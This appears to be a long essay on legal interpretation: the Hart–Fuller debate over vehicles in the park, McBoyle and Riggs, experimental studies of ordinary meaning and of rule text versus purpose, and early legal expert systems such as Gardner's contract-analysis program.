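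McBoyle's case is a better test of the dispute than Elmer's, because the rule in McBoyle's case was unclear. Dworkin could say that the principle of fair warning bound Holmes, who did not write as if he could have decided either way. Hart could say that judges also have a duty to carry out a legislature's purposes, and that no law settled how Holmes should weigh that duty against fair warning. Dworkin seems right about how judges see their task. But unless something in the law determines how much weight each principle gets, two judges who accept the same principles can reach different results without either making a mistake, and that is most of what Hart meant by discretion. *Are there any rules?*, by Timothy Endicott, uses *Riggs* to defend a related point, that people can disagree deeply about what the law requires even if the law is a system of rules.

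### What the lawmakers would have said

Earl asked what the legislature would have done if it had thought of murderers, and decided the case on the answer. Holmes refused to decide his case that way, although he allowed that Congress would very likely have used broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. The decisions are compatible if courts may use a statute's purpose to narrow a rule but not to widen a criminal one. Earl set no such limit, and quoted with approval writers who said that courts could enlarge a statute's words as well as restrict them. But his decision settled who should own a farm and did not affect anyone's liberty.

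The cases also differ in what better drafting could have done. Adding "or aircraft" to the statute would have removed the doubt about McBoyle's aeroplane. More precise wording about how to make and revoke a will would only have strengthened Elmer's claim, because the law lacked an exception for murderers.

Even a well-drafted exception for killers would not have settled every case. The code of Lower Canada barred anyone convicted of killing "the deceased" from inheriting, and such a clause would have disinherited Elmer. But New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) reports a case that the clause would probably not cover. The husband's wife, whom he had not killed, died after her mother, and he claimed the mother's estate through his wife. The court relied on *Riggs* and refused his claim. In a 2001 opinion by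 Ciparick, New York's highest court let a killer's innocent relatives inherit because the victim had named them in her own will.

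## What people, dictionaries and usage data count as a vehicle

Holmes decided McBoyle's case partly on a claim about what "vehicle" means in everyday speech, a claim he had no good way to check. Judges often make such claims because they usually start with a text's ordinary meaning, which is what its words convey to ordinary readers. Most rely on their own sense of English or on a dictionary, and a few now search large collections of text. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), Tobia examined whether dictionaries and text searches lead people to the same answers they would give without help.

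### What people say without help

Kevin Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown University, ran four online experiments. The most useful one for Hart's example compared 201 members of the public, 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 96 American judges. He had invited about 700 judges, so those who replied may not be typical.

Tobia randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first group used only their own concept of a vehicle to judge whether each of 25 things was one. The second used a dictionary definition, and the third used data about how writers use the word. To keep the second and third groups from relying on what they already knew about vehicles, he replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", and asked them whether a car, a bicycle or a canoe, for example, was an ailac.

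Every judge who relied on her own concept said that buses, trucks and ambulances are vehicles. Only 8 per cent said the same of a pair of crutches. Most people counted bicycles but rejected roller skates, toy cars and baby carriers worn on the shoulder. The public, the students and the judges split roughly in half over canoes, and skateboards also caused a lot of disagreement. Tobia's error rates imply that about 83 per cent of the judges counted a horse-drawn carriage, and that between half and three-quarters counted an aeroplane. Small minorities mean little in these results, because about one in twenty members of the public denied that "a vehicle" is a vehicle.

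For this word at least, the answers support Hart's claim that a general word has standard instances, and they show that some things are plainly not vehicles. Most people accepted two of Hart's doubtful cases, bicycles and aeroplanes, but rejected roller skates and toy cars. Hart had in mind a toy car with an electric motor, though, whereas Tobia asked only about "a toy car". A majority also doesn't make a case plain. If more than a quarter of judges deny that an aeroplane is a vehicle, English usage has not settled whether it is one.

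An even split is harder to interpret, because a yes-or-no question doesn't show how sure people were. Half the participants may have been sure that a canoe is a vehicle and the other half sure that it isn't, or nearly all may have been guessing. Either would put the canoe in Hart's penumbra, but confident people who disagree are more likely to end up in court.

The judges' answers closely resembled everyone else's, though judges were somewhat more likely to say yes. Legal training therefore seems to give judges no special insight into what "vehicle" means, even if they may have the authority to decide whether a canoe counts as one.

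### What a definition lets in

Tobia defined an ailac as "a means of carrying or transporting something" and, in a second sense, "an agent of transmission: carrier". Nearly every judge who used this definition counted canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as ailacs. Most also counted the baby carrier, and 32 per cent counted the crutches, four times the share among judges who relied on their own concept of a vehicle.

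Dictionary editors have to cover every acceptable use of a word in a few lines, so their definitions tend to be broad. Tobia argues that it is a fallacy to conclude that something falls within a word's ordinary meaning because it fits the definition. This weakens Tamanaha's argument about pushchairs, because it took a dictionary definition as the plain meaning of "vehicle". Judges who used the definition gave noticeably different answers about pushchairs from judges who relied on their own concept of a vehicle.

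The two groups also differed over whether a broken truck used as a Second World War monument was still a vehicle. Fuller's truck was in perfect working order, so Tobia's is closer to Schauer's idea of a former vehicle. The difference between the groups shows that a dictionary is a poor way to settle the question.

Judges often notice that dictionary definitions are broad. Tobia searched court opinions for sentences and paragraphs that contained "dictionary" and either "broad" or "narrow", and found "broad" in about 70 per cent of them. Many of the Supreme Court examples mentioned a definition's breadth as a reason not to follow it.

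A judge can also choose among definitions. When Justice Clarence Thomas argued that execution by lethal injection was not "cruel", he quoted old definitions of the word as applied to people, such as "pleased with hurting others". The same dictionaries separately defined "cruel" as applied to things, and Webster's definition included "causing pain, grief or distress". A punishment is a thing, and this second definition covers far more punishments than the first.

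### How writers use the word

Thomas Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Stephen Mouritsen, a lawyer, wanted judges to replace guesses about usage with evidence that anyone could check. They recommended corpus linguistics, the study of language through large searchable collections of text called corpora. They tried the method on Hart's rule in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018).

They first looked for words that tend to occur near "vehicle" in recent American news. The top fifty included "electric", "motor" and "plug-in", but neither "bicycle" nor "airplane". They then read a random sample of 100 passages containing "vehicle". Cars accounted for 91, and the others included a bus, an ambulance, a cargo ship, a jet ski and three metaphorical uses, such as a city described as a vehicle for development. No passage referred to a bicycle, an aeroplane or roller skates.

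Usage was somewhat different in older texts. In the 1950s, when Hart and Fuller were writing, about 65 per cent of the uses of "vehicle" referred to cars and another 30 per cent to spacecraft or missile defence. Lee and Mouritsen found no use of the word for an aeroplane in that decade. They also found none in the 1910s and 1920s, which they searched because Congress passed the statute in McBoyle's case in 1919.

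It was less clear whether bicycles count as vehicles. One writer mentioned "bicycles and other vehicles", which implies that they do, while another reported collisions "between bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles", which implies that they don't. Both phrases are normal English. People seem to use the word more broadly or narrowly depending on what they are contrasting it with.

Lee and Mouritsen concluded that if ordinary meaning is the most common use, "vehicle" means a car. They thought this reading would also be fair to the public, since a ban that covered bicycles might surprise people who thought of cars when they read the sign. They could not settle whether "vehicle" includes golf carts, which never appeared in their data.

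Tobia gave some participants usage data for "vehicle": a list of about fifty words that often occur near it and nine sample sentences, with "ailac" in place of the word. Their answers were much narrower than other people's. Only 68 per cent of the judges given this data counted a bus as an "ailac", while every judge who relied on their own concept of a vehicle counted a bus as one. About 25 per cent of the judges given the data counted a horse-drawn carriage, and 19 per cent an aeroplane. In an earlier experiment with 206 members of the public, only half of those who used the same data counted a bus.

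If people's own concept of a vehicle is the standard, dictionary definitions therefore led them to include too much, and usage data led them to leave out too much. Tobia measured the error by counting something as a vehicle if more than half the people using their own concept said it was one. By that test, about 30 per cent of the judges' answers were wrong with either method. These error rates depend on the threshold, which nobody has justified. If we require 90 per cent agreement, fewer things count as vehicles, so the error falls to about 21 per cent for usage data and rises to 51 per cent for the dictionary.

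Tobia calculated these figures for someone who relies on one source alone. A judge also knows what "vehicle" means and can read the rest of the statute, so the figures do not show how often real judges go wrong.

His last experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond "vehicle". It involved 2,835 people and ten terms, including "weapon", "furniture" and "food", and used a different dictionary and collection of texts. The answers again differed widely from people's own concepts.

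Usage data leave out some of the things a word covers, partly because speakers prefer more informative words. Someone who sees sharks in the water shouts "sharks", not "fish", even though they know that sharks are fish. Pilots and reporters likewise have little reason to call an aeroplane a vehicle. Tobia uses the term "Nonappearance Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a use missing from the data falls outside a word's ordinary meaning.

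Lee and Mouritsen came close to this fallacy when they asked whether an aeroplane was "even a possible sense" of "vehicle", given that they had found no examples. But they also warned that a rare use might be like the dodo, an unusual bird but still a bird. They were right, so the fact that people mention cars more often than bicycles can't settle whether a bicycle is an unusual vehicle or not a vehicle at all.

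### Typical vehicles and technical ones

Tobia explains the results with prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. On this theory, some members of a category are better examples than others, and people sort things by comparing them with the clearest examples rather than checking them against a list of necessary features. When Rosch asked people to rate examples, they agreed closely that a robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich is, and that a car is a better example of a vehicle than a yacht is. People also take longer to classify a penguin as a bird than to classify a robin as one.

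To test this explanation, Tobia asked participants to rate on separate scales whether each of ten things was a "prototypical" vehicle and whether it was "technically" a vehicle. He used the ratings of the 82 people who showed they understood the difference, and compared them with the answers from his first experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly.

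| Answers from the first experiment | Correlation with "prototypically" | Correlation with "technically" |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary definition | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Own concept | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Ten objects are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is clear. People given usage data tended to count only typical vehicles, while people given the dictionary tended to count anything that technically qualifies. People who relied on their own concept of a vehicle almost always meant "technically, yes" when they said yes.

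Mateusz Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* (2020) compares prototype theory with Hart's account. Both start from clear examples and place other cases by how closely they resemble those examples. When Hart's judge asks whether roller skates are sufficiently like a car, the judge is making the kind of comparison Rosch studied. Prototype theory also helps explain how people can agree on the plain cases even though, as Waismann argued, nobody can complete the definition.

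But a case can belong to the core without being typical. An ostrich is a poor example of a bird, but it is clearly a bird, and a law protecting birds protects it as fully as it protects a robin. Tobia cites a 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong and two colleagues in which participants rated 4 a better example of an even number than 34, although both are divisible by two. People can therefore rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when membership is not a matter of degree.

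Typicality is a matter of degree, but a park keeper has to either admit a canoe or turn it away, even if only half the public thinks it is a vehicle. Prototype theory doesn't specify how much resemblance is enough, or which resemblances matter. A toy car looks more like a car than a canoe does, but people rejected the toy car as a vehicle and split over the canoe. Hart thought someone has to make this choice in light of the rule's purpose, and Rosch's findings don't remove that need.

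A drafter can sometimes show whether she wants a broad or a narrow reading. Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might cover only typical ones. The judges in McBoyle's case faced the same question and disagreed about how broadly to read the general phrase at the end of the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act's definition of "motor vehicle".

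### Whether the survey is a fair test

Lee and Mouritsen reply in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that Tobia simply assumed that people's survey answers reveal the ordinary meaning. They argue that answering a survey is not a natural use of language. People may reflect on a word in a way they never do in conversation, or give the answer they think the researcher expects. Many linguists have come to distrust people's reports about their own language and trust recorded usage more when the two conflict.

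This objection only partly succeeds. Much of the research Lee and Mouritsen cite concerns whether speakers can judge if a sentence is grammatical, which people seldom have to do. But people do have to decide whether something is a vehicle when they apply a rule. A cyclist who reads the sign at the park gate has to classify her bicycle, and so does the keeper who stops her. A survey question resembles that task more closely than a newspaper article does. Survey answers are not conclusive, but Lee and Mouritsen give little reason to think that searching news reports would provide better evidence about canoes.

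They are right that Tobia asked about the word alone, without the context of a park, an insurance policy or a registration law. Someone may call a bicycle a vehicle and still think the park sign allows bicycles. His percentages therefore describe the core of the word, which may differ from the core of the rule, as Hart accepted in 1983. The missing context matters less for his comparison of methods, because a judge who opens a dictionary also looks up the word by itself.

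The missing context is also hard to find in a text collection. When Lee and Mouritsen searched for "vehicle" near "park", about 40 per cent of the results concerned cars with the gear lever in "park". Others concerned cars on streets near a park. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) took a more promising approach in *Statutory Interpretation From The Outside*. They gave 4,500 Americans and a sample of law students hypothetical scenarios to test whether ordinary readers follow the linguistic canons that judges use.

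Lee and Mouritsen also complain that Tobia never told participants how broadly to take "vehicle". Courts use "ordinary meaning" in several senses, including a possible meaning, a common one, the most frequent one and the most typical one. If Tobia had told people which to apply, he would have decided in advance part of what he wanted to find out. But the complaint is partly justified, because his own correlations suggest that people answered a technical question. A court that equates ordinary meaning with typical meaning could say that the usage data were fairly accurate and the survey was too broad. Tobia does not claim to have settled which sense courts should prefer, and thinks that better measurements may not settle it either.

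Their remaining criticisms concern the materials. Tobia used a very broad definition, although Lee and Mouritsen had also discussed a narrower one that referred to automobiles. In his last experiment he used the first full definition from another dictionary, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. This only partly answers the criticism, because a real judge can look past the first definition.

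They also blame his design for the narrow results from usage data. Nine sentences are a small sample compared with the hundred that Lee and Mouritsen read. A larger sample might have helped with buses, but it would hardly have helped with aeroplanes, because their own searches found no example.

### Whether readers agree that a text is unclear

Several legal doctrines depend on how much disagreement makes a text unclear. One is the rule of lenity, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt when a criminal statute is unclear enough. Lee and Mouritsen note that Supreme Court opinions disagree on how unclear the statute must be. Some require a "grievous ambiguity", while Justice Antonin Scalia thought a reasonable doubt was enough. Lawyers here use "ambiguity" loosely, for any text with more than one plausible reading.

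*Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010), by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, reports a survey of nearly 1,000 law students. When asked whether a statute was ambiguous, the students gave answers that depended strongly on which outcome they preferred as a matter of policy. This bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree about what the statute meant.

The result is awkward for Hart, because a judge on his account must decide whether a case is in the penumbra before she knows whether she has a choice. If she wants to keep bicycles out of the park, she may honestly find the word "vehicle" clear and believe she is only applying the rule. As a simple safeguard, the study suggests that she ask herself how other people would read the sign.

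That question reduces one bias but not false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people share our own view. Tobia cites research on this tendency. A judge with no opinion about boats in parks may still assume that everyone classifies canoes as she does. If she asked her colleagues, she could learn that about half of them disagree, but she would be unlikely to discover this by thinking harder about the word.

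## Whether people follow a rule's text or its purpose

People may judge what the park sign forbids by its purpose as well as its words, so we can't infer what they think it forbids just from what they call a vehicle. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) treated the dispute between Hart and Fuller as partly a disagreement about how people reason. They tested this in four experiments, mostly with Brazilian volunteers recruited through social media.

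### New shoes and muddy feet

The experimenters wrote cases in which a rule's text and its purpose either agree or conflict. In one, John wants to keep his flat clean and hangs up a sign that reads "no shoes allowed in the house". A guest in dirty boots violates the text and defeats the purpose, while a guest with clean bare feet does neither. A guest who tries on brand-new shoes violates the text but leaves the floor clean. A guest with muddy bare feet obeys the text but dirties the floor. Schauer calls a rule overinclusive when it covers harmless conduct, such as wearing the new shoes, and underinclusive when it misses harmful conduct, such as coming in with muddy feet.

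Hart and Fuller would agree about the dirty boots and the clean feet. The experimenters reasoned that if Hart was right, more people should say the new shoes broke the rule than say the muddy feet did, and that if Fuller was right, fewer should. This reading of Hart fits what he wrote in 1958 better than his later view, which allowed a legal system to follow a rule's purpose.

Two hundred volunteers judged cases under four rules: John's rule, a ban on vehicles in the park, a ban on sleeping at a station and a ban on mobile phones in class. The table gives the estimated share who said that someone had broken the rule, pooled across all four rules.

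| Example | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | Share who found a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes | 93% |
| New shoes | Yes | No | 62% |
| Muddy bare feet | No | Yes | 22% |
| Clean bare feet | No | No | 4% |

The text mattered more than the purpose, but both had large effects. The odds that a participant would find a breach were about 43 times as high when the text was broken and about 8 times as high when the purpose was defeated. Fuller's judge, who reads the station rule as covering the man with the blanket but not the dozing passenger, would probably have been in the minority on both men. But the experimenters asked only about the breach, so she could have agreed with the majority that the passenger broke the rule and still declined to fine him.

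Hart's rule against vehicles in the park was the only one that did not fit the pattern. The case meant to break its text but not its purpose involved a toy car, and most participants did not think it broke the text. Their average rating was 2.5 on a scale from 1 ("clearly not") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Tobia's participants also denied that a toy car is a vehicle. The result does not support Fuller's view, because a case can't show whether people prefer purpose to text unless they think the two conflict.

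### The guide dog and the dog in the handbag

An earlier experiment used a single rule, a restaurant owner's ban on dogs. The owner introduced it after a dog ran about, jumped and barked, and said the aim was to spare customers the nuisance. Each of 272 volunteers read four of eight cases, decided whether someone had broken the rule, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the animal was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

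Ninety per cent of participants found a breach when a woman used her handbag to bring in a quiet dog that looked like a teddy bear. Only 27 per cent found one when a robot dog came in, although participants thought the robot bothered customers much more. Each extra point on the scale for whether it was a dog raised the odds of finding a breach by 57 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for each extra point on the scale for how much it bothered customers.

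Participants were as sure that the guide dog was a dog as they were about the dog in the handbag, and thought it bothered customers just as little. Yet only 48 per cent said that the guide dog broke the rule. Neither the owner's words nor the owner's aim explains the difference. Participants presumably thought it wrong to turn away a blind customer, and some may have known of laws that give guide dogs access.

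Struchiner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a rule's specific purpose from morality in general, and they use an ambulance to show how the two can conflict. If the park authority banned vehicles to prevent accidents, letting an ambulance drive through works against that purpose but may still be right. Some of the apparent support for Fuller in these experiments may therefore be a more general reluctance to condemn people who have done nothing morally wrong.

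### Adding a question about blame

The next experiment used 24 unclear cases. In one, a young woman causes a fatal accident while typing on her phone, and Congress then forbids drivers to send text messages. Felipe dictates a message to his phone while driving and causes a serious accident. He has sent a text message, but without using his hands or taking his eyes off the road.

This time each of the 175 volunteers answered only one kind of question: whether the person had broken the rule, whether he had done what its text described, or whether he was morally to blame. The experimenters then compared the average answers for each case. Judgements that someone had broken the rule correlated with judgements about the text (0.55) and about blame (0.61), so the text no longer had the greater influence. Under one rule, about objects at a fair, participants mostly agreed that the person had done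 what the text described, but nobody blamed him and most denied that he had broken the rule. Each average rests on only about ten answers, so a single case like this one is weak evidence.

The result is consistent with Hart's view, because he expected people to look beyond the words in unclear cases. But the experimenters had also stopped asking each person several questions at once, and this might have caused the change. To test this, they returned to clear cases in which text and purpose conflict, and varied which questions 364 new volunteers answered together.

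When the experimenters did not ask about blame, participants' agreement that the person had broken the rule averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, both for harmless conduct that broke the rule's text and for harmful conduct that obeyed it. When participants also had to say whether the person was to blame, the average for harmless conduct that broke the text rose to 4.6, while the average for harmful conduct that obeyed it stayed at 3.5. Adding a question about the text made no clear difference.

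Struchiner and colleagues describe this as a shift from spontaneous to analytic judgement. On their account, people who answer spontaneously mix text and morality, and people who have to consider blame separately pay more attention to the text. But the experimenters added a question about blame without giving anyone more time to think. Someone who has just said a driver is blameless may assume the next question is about something else, and so answer it according to the rule's text. Among participants with legal training, the shift was also weaker and could have been due to chance.

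Another explanation, which the experimenters take from the philosophers John Turri and Peter Blouw, also fits the data. People may think a rule is simply its text but hesitate to say that a blameless person broke it, because this sounds like an accusation. Once they have stated that he is not to blame, they can say that he broke the rule. If this explanation is right, Hart described the ordinary idea of a rule correctly, and moral feeling merely interferes with how people apply it. If purpose is instead part of the idea, Fuller was partly right.

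### Ranking vehicles, breaches and nuisances

In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023) showed people possible vehicles two at a time and asked them to choose one from each pair. They turned these choices into a score for each object, much as chess federations calculate ratings from wins and losses. A wide gap between two scores means that people nearly always chose the same object, and a narrow gap means that they were divided. A yes-or-no question would give the same result for any two objects that everyone accepts as vehicles, even if one is a much clearer case than the other.

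Tanswell and colleagues asked one group of participants to choose the better example of a vehicle, another to choose the worse violation of a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", and a third to choose the bigger nuisance in a park. These rankings can differ. A quiet electric car is a better example of a vehicle than a petrol-driven skateboard, but the skateboard may annoy more people. The ranking of violations should follow the ranking of vehicles if a breach depends only on what "vehicle" means, and the ranking of nuisances if it depends only on harm. The study found that both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the rule influenced the ranking of violations, which agrees with the Brazilian results.

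However, the wording of the question may partly explain why harm influenced the ranking. A lorry and a small car both plainly break the rule, but people may call the lorry the worse violation because it does more damage. The method also makes people choose between a pram and a pair of roller skates even if they think the sign allows both. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what makes a breach seem serious than of what counts as a breach. The sign might also have purposes other than preventing nuisance, and a visitor who thought it was there for safety might rank the objects differently.

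### How people decide what a rule is for

In the Brazilian experiments, researchers told participants who judged the dog rule or John's rule what its purpose was. With real rules, people often have to work out the purpose themselves. In *Purposes in law and in life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues distinguish three things that lawyers might mean by a rule's purpose: the goal its makers originally intended, the goal that would best justify it morally, or the goal it serves in current practice.

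They show why purpose matters with the case of John Yates, a fisherman caught with undersized fish. Yates told a crew member to throw the fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a statute against destroying records, documents or "tangible objects". An appeal court upheld his conviction because fish are tangible objects. The Supreme Court reversed it in *Yates v. United States* (2015), and the main opinion relied on the legislature's aim of stopping accountants and other professionals from covering up financial fraud.

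That argument appeals to what the lawmakers originally wanted. A judge who asked what would best justify the statute might decide that it should protect every kind of official investigation, including one into fishing. Another judge might look at what prosecutors and courts now use the statute for. Judges could follow the statute's purpose in any of these three ways and still disagree about Yates.

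In four experiments with lay people and lawyers, Almeida and colleagues found that current practice influenced participants' views of a rule's purpose more than original intention or moral value did. People seem to judge the purposes of physical objects the same way. If everyone in an office keeps pens in a mug, we may say the mug is for pens, although the potter made it for coffee.

This finding complicates the support that the other experiments give Fuller. He thought that finding a rule's purpose meant asking what the rule ought to achieve, so people who infer the purpose from current practice are not quite doing what he recommended. Current practice is also a poor check on officials, because they create it. If park keepers have for years used a ban on vehicles mainly to turn away street traders with carts, visitors may conclude that the ban is meant to keep out traders, even if the authority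 only wanted quiet and has no good reason to exclude traders.

### Matching another person's answer

People who apply a rule often need to know how others will apply it. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, tested whether this need leads them to follow the text. Their studies involved 5,794 people and included a survey in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the rules from the studies, which aims to prevent accidents by punishing any driver whose breath test shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used mouthwash containing alcohol violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and the reverse is true of a driver who has taken ecstasy.

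Participants generally relied more on the text than on the purpose, but how much more varied widely between countries, because moral views of the driver's conduct affected people's answers more in some countries than in others. Legal experts were more likely than lay people to set their moral views aside, and so kept closer to the text. The Brazilian experiment with the four rules had found no such difference. Among its legally trained participants, 58 per cent found a breach when someone broke only the text and 25 per cent when someone defeated only the purpose, almost the same percentages as for the whole group.

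Hannikainen and colleagues then had people play a game in pairs. The players could not communicate and had an incentive to give the same answer about whether someone had broken a rule. This made them follow the literal meaning more closely. The explanation is that the literal meaning serves as a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out to everyone. Two friends who lose each other at a fair may both go back to the entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, a player can't be sure whether her partner disapproves of the driver who used mouthwash, but she knows that her partner has read the same words.

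Experience with a partner can provide a different focal point. In *Law's Many Users* (2025), the University of Tartu's abstracts for a November 2025 conference, Salima Issina-Shorman, Ivar Hannikainen and Christophe Heintz describe two experiments that extend the game. In the first, which involved 176 people, participants who had matched answers with a partner later judged new cases with the same partner. They were more likely to find a breach in the mouthwash case and none in the ecstasy case if the partner had followed the text rather than the purpose.

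When a partner had found a breach in a case like the mouthwash one, some participants concluded that the partner was strict, not that the partner followed the text. Like Hart's boy at the church door, they had to guess what the example was meant to teach.

The second experiment, with 175 people, introduced a new rule. Participants whose partner had followed the text still tended to follow it, but a partner's earlier reliance on purpose no longer had any effect. This is perhaps because "follow the text" gives fairly definite guidance under a new rule, while two people who agree to follow the rule's purpose may still disagree about what conduct defeats that purpose. So people can coordinate on a rule's purpose, but the habit seems harder to carry over to a new rule.

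### From readers to judges

Hart and Fuller were partly making claims about what people do, which experiments can test. Most participants judged that harmless conduct broke the rule, which makes it hard to maintain that a rule's purpose always determines what people take it to forbid. But Struchiner and colleagues go too far in treating this as evidence against the stronger claim that nobody can apply a rule without understanding its purpose. In the experiments that compared text with purpose most directly, they told participants what the rules were for. Participants could set the purpose aside, but this doesn't show how they would have understood the rule without knowing its purpose.

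The answers people give can bear on whether judges ought to follow the text, but they don't settle it. *Legal Interpretation as Coordination* (2025) argues that judges try to interpret rules as their colleagues, other officials and the public would. The plain meaning is often a focal point for all of them, so a judge who follows it helps keep the law uniform and predictable.

The argument works best where people mainly want to agree. Ubertone (2026), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, discusses the legal philosopher Bruno Celano's view that fixing the meaning of a legal text is more like a struggle than an ordinary conversation. McBoyle and his prosecutor, for example, each wanted the meaning of "vehicle" that would win the case. Ubertone compares this struggle to a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, so each has a reason to agree but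 also a reason to hold out for their own choice.

Even judges who only want to agree with one another must decide how much weight to give agreement. A judge who convicts the driver who used mouthwash makes the law easier to predict but punishes someone who endangered nobody. The coordination game rewarded players for matching, whatever their answer, so its results don't show which of these effects matters more.

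Almeida and colleagues give a different reason for judges to consider such studies, though they say other reasons can outweigh it. People can follow a rule only if they understand it, so a judge should give some weight to how the people it addresses are likely to read it. This reason doesn't always favour everyday meanings. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* argues from experiments that judges who want to be faithful to ordinary people must also consider technical legal meanings.

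A judge who wanted to defer to the public would also have to choose which of its answers to follow. The Brazilian participants answered differently about similar cases depending on whether the experimenters also asked about blame, and there is no neutral way to decide which answers show what they really thought. The experimenters note that people who want a more moral idea of law could encourage spontaneous judgement, while their opponents could encourage analysis.

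If most people say that the driver who used mouthwash broke the law, the judge has some evidence that the law gave him fair warning. She still has to decide whether to punish him, which depends on whether her legal system lets her make exceptions and on what would happen if other judges made them too.

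## A program that separates clear legal cases from unclear ones

A judge who is unsure whether a canoe is a vehicle can reread the statute, ask a colleague or consider why the authority made the rule, but a program that applies fixed rules cannot proceed until somebody tells it the answer. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have therefore often automated only the core of a rule and left the penumbra to people. This requires a way to tell core cases from penumbral ones, and in the 1980s Anne Gardner wrote a program at Stanford that tried to do so.

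### If-then rules and undefined words

In 1986 a group at Imperial College London published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a computer program. The program stores the Act as if-then rules and deduces from them whether someone is a citizen. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* (1997), explain that such a program treats its definitions as complete, so if no rule shows that a person is a citizen, it concludes that they are not. But every chain of definitions ends in words that no rule defines, and the user has to say whether those words apply.

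Two such terms might be "aged over 65 years" and having good cause for a late claim. The program treats both as yes-or-no questions. A birth certificate settles the first. Two officials could disagree about the second if the claimant had been nursing a sick parent, and the program would then deduce opposite results for the same person without making a logical mistake. Bench-Capon and Visser call this open texture. They use the term more loosely than Waismann did, for any legal concept whose application the law leaves courts to settle case by case.

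Hart had argued that nobody can decide penumbral cases by deduction, the only method these programs used. Richard Susskind, who wrote on legal expert systems, defended them anyway. According to Gordon's *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues* (1990), Susskind trusted lawyers to know when a case called for other methods. Bench-Capon and Visser find it "not very satisfactory" to limit programs to easy cases, because those cases are difficult to pick out and much of legal reasoning is resolving the hard ones.

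A programmer can also write separate rules for when a concept applies and when it doesn't, so that the program gives no answer if a case meets neither set. This leaves cases in the penumbra unanswered only if the programmer wrote the rules cautiously. For example, a rule that anything covering the head is a hat would classify the hood of a coat as a hat, even though that case is unclear.

### What Gardner's program takes in

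Gardner chose the law of offer and acceptance, which determines whether an exchange of messages has produced a contract. Her program analysed law school examination questions, in which the student reads a story and identifies the points lawyers could argue about. The examiner supplies the facts, so nobody has to decide which witness to believe.

The program can't read the story, however, so Gardner first translated it into statements in formal logic. Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* calls this an "agonizing hand process". One short sentence from a telegram became more than a dozen lines.

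The program represents the law as a network of legal situations, such as "no legal relations", "offer pending" and "contract exists". It takes the events in order and checks whether each one moves the parties from one situation to another. Every move has conditions. For example, an offer must have reasonably certain terms, and the person making it must appear ready to be bound. If-then rules define some of these conditions, including everyday ones, because Gardner wanted to combine professional knowledge with common sense (*The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, 1983).

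For terms the rules leave undefined, the program compares the new facts with a stock of examples. *Issue Spotting in a System for Searching Interpretation Spaces* (Gordon, 1989) describes these examples as cases that are all supposed to be clear. They are not full precedents with a judge's reasoning.

### How it labels a question

The program turns to its examples both when the rules run out and when they have already given an answer, as a check on that answer. Its main tests work like this:

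| What the rules give | What the matching examples show | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Nothing against it | Easy |
| One answer | The opposite answer | Hard |
| Competing answers | Examples not needed | Hard |
| No answer | One answer | Easy |
| No answer | Both answers | Hard |
| No answer | No example matches | Hard |

Rules compete when lawyers disagree about what the law is, which can happen when courts in different states have decided a point differently. The program doesn't choose between competing rules. It answers the easy questions and, for each hard one, splits its analysis into branches that assume different answers. Its output is a tree of possible outcomes, leaving the hard questions to a judge or jury.

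These tests are a fair first attempt at Hart's distinction, because they treat a case as plain when it resembles a familiar one and nothing in the program counts against it. They also improve on the nationality program, which could not mark a question as open to argument. But the results depend on which rules and examples Gardner put in. If she had stored only examples that favour one side, the program would classify a disputed question as easy.

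### A carload of salt

Gardner's main problem begins on 1 July, when Buyer telegraphs Seller that he has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately. He asks, "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt [hundredweight]?" The program has to decide whether this is an offer.

The telegram gives a price and a quantity but no terms of payment, and it is worded as a question, not a promise. In Greenspun's account of the analysis, the program finds eight ways to interpret the telegram under its rules, only one of which produces an offer. Some of the others are silly, such as treating the remark about customers as the possible offer. The two serious ones are that the terms may not be certain enough and that Buyer may not have appeared ready to be bound. Since both leave the parties with no legal relations, the program merges them and continues with two versions of the story, one with an offer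 pending and one without.

On 12 July, Seller replies, "Accept your offer carload of salt, immediate shipment, terms cash on delivery." If Buyer had made an offer, this reply could be an acceptance, or it could be a counteroffer because it adds a payment term. If Buyer had only made an inquiry, Seller had nothing to accept, but the reply might itself be an offer.

The next day Buyer posts a purchase order that accepts "Seller's offer of July 12". A printed clause on the back allows thirty days for payment, which conflicts with cash on delivery. Then somebody else offers Buyer salt at $2.30, and he telegraphs Seller to reject the deal. The telegram arrives that day and the purchase order the day after. A lawyer would ask whether an acceptance takes effect when someone posts it or when it arrives. By the end the program has nine versions of the dispute.

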